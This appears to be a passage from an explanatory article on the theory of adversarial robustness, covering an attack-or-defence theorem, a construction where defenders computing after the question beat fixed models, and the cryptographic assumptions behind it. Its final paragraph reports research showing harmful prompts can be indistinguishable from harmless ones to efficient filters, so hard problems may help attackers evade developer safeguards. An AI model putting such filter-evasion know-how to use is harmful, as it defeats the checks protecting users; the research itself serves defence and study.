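The general guarantees are much weaker. If a learner can get the ordinary error rate below 1%, the theorem guarantees that either an attack or a defence exists. The attack would cause errors at least 10% of the time. The defence would, against each attacker, either keep the error rate below 25% or flag attacked and ordinary inputs at rates that differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the defence flags 1% of ordinary inputs, the defender would need to see about 4 million attacked inputs before a difference that small exceeded the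 statistical noise.

These figures still improve on the earlier result in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which included a third possibility, a watermark that lets owners prove a model is theirs. The newer proof shows that a quadratic gap makes this option unnecessary.

Gluch and colleagues consider either outcome good news, because defenders can use a defence if one exists and otherwise stop looking for one at that level of computation. But the theorem doesn't show which outcome applies to a given task. It also covers only defenders with roughly the square of the attacker's computation, whereas a cipher protects a user with far less computation than the attacker.

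### Computing after the input arrives

On some tasks, a defender can do better by waiting for the input. Gluch and colleagues prove this for generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. They construct a task on which every fixed published model fails, but a defender who computes after seeing the question succeeds.

The task uses a long computation in which each step depends on the one before, so parallel computers can't speed it up much. A question gives the state of the computation after $\ell$ steps and a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer gives a state at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further on, with its own proof. For example, the answer to a question at step 10,000 must reach at least step 10,100. Half of the questions are encrypted to hide $\ell$, using a method that lets people compute on the data without decrypting it.

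Suppose the defender can train for at most $S$ steps. An attacker can feed each of the published model's answers back to it as a new question. After about $2\sqrt{S}$ rounds, the questions are about $S$ steps along the chain, where the model runs out of prepared answers. The attacker finds the first question the model gets wrong and submits an encrypted version, which the defender can't distinguish from an ordinary encrypted question.

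A defender who computes after the question arrives can start from the state given in the question and run the chain for another $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps. An attacker limited to about $S$ steps can't produce a valid question much beyond step $S$, so the defender needs at most about $\sqrt{S}$ further steps. If $S$ is a trillion, the attack on the fixed model takes about 2 million rounds, while this defender needs about a million steps per question, plus the overhead of encryption and proofs.

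The active defender therefore needs much less computation per question than the attackers it withstands. The gap favours the defender, as with a cipher, but it is quadratic rather than exponential. The task has no transferable attack of size $S$ against defenders of size about $\sqrt{S}$, because the active defender's method of answering would defeat any such attack. It has no adversarial defence either, so a generative task can lack both when the gap in computation is slightly less than quadratic. It is still unknown whether every generative task must have one or the other when the gap is larger.

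A second construction uses data in place of computation. Every fixed model trained on about $K$ examples fails, but a defender who trains on that many can succeed by drawing about $\sqrt{K}$ fresh examples after receiving the question.

No such separation exists for classification, because a defender could use the slower computation in the flagging rule to check the published model, and any disagreement would reveal a mistake. In a generative task, two different answers can both be valid, so disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

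### Assumptions and real systems

The attack-or-defence theorem for classification needs no cryptographic assumption, but it shows only that suitable circuits exist and gives no practical way to find them. The result for the generative task relies on several strong assumptions: that some computations can't be sped up much by parallel machines, that anyone can extend a proof of correct computation one step at a time, and that a special form of encryption allows computation on encrypted data. Cryptographers have candidates for all of these but have not proved them secure.

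The generative result offers some theoretical support for experiments in which reasoning models resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. However, the active defender in the proof computes its answer without using the published model. Gluch and colleagues say this differs from a trained model that reasons for longer, and they leave open whether any task requires a robust defender to reuse what the model has learned.

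Evidence from real systems is less encouraging. In a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others, image defences that did extra computation on each input were no more robust than fixed ones once the attacks took that computation into account. For language models, a 2025 paper by Ball and others shows that harmful prompts can be impossible for any efficient filter to distinguish from harmless ones. The kind of hard problem that protects a cipher may therefore help attackers get harmful prompts past a developer's filter.
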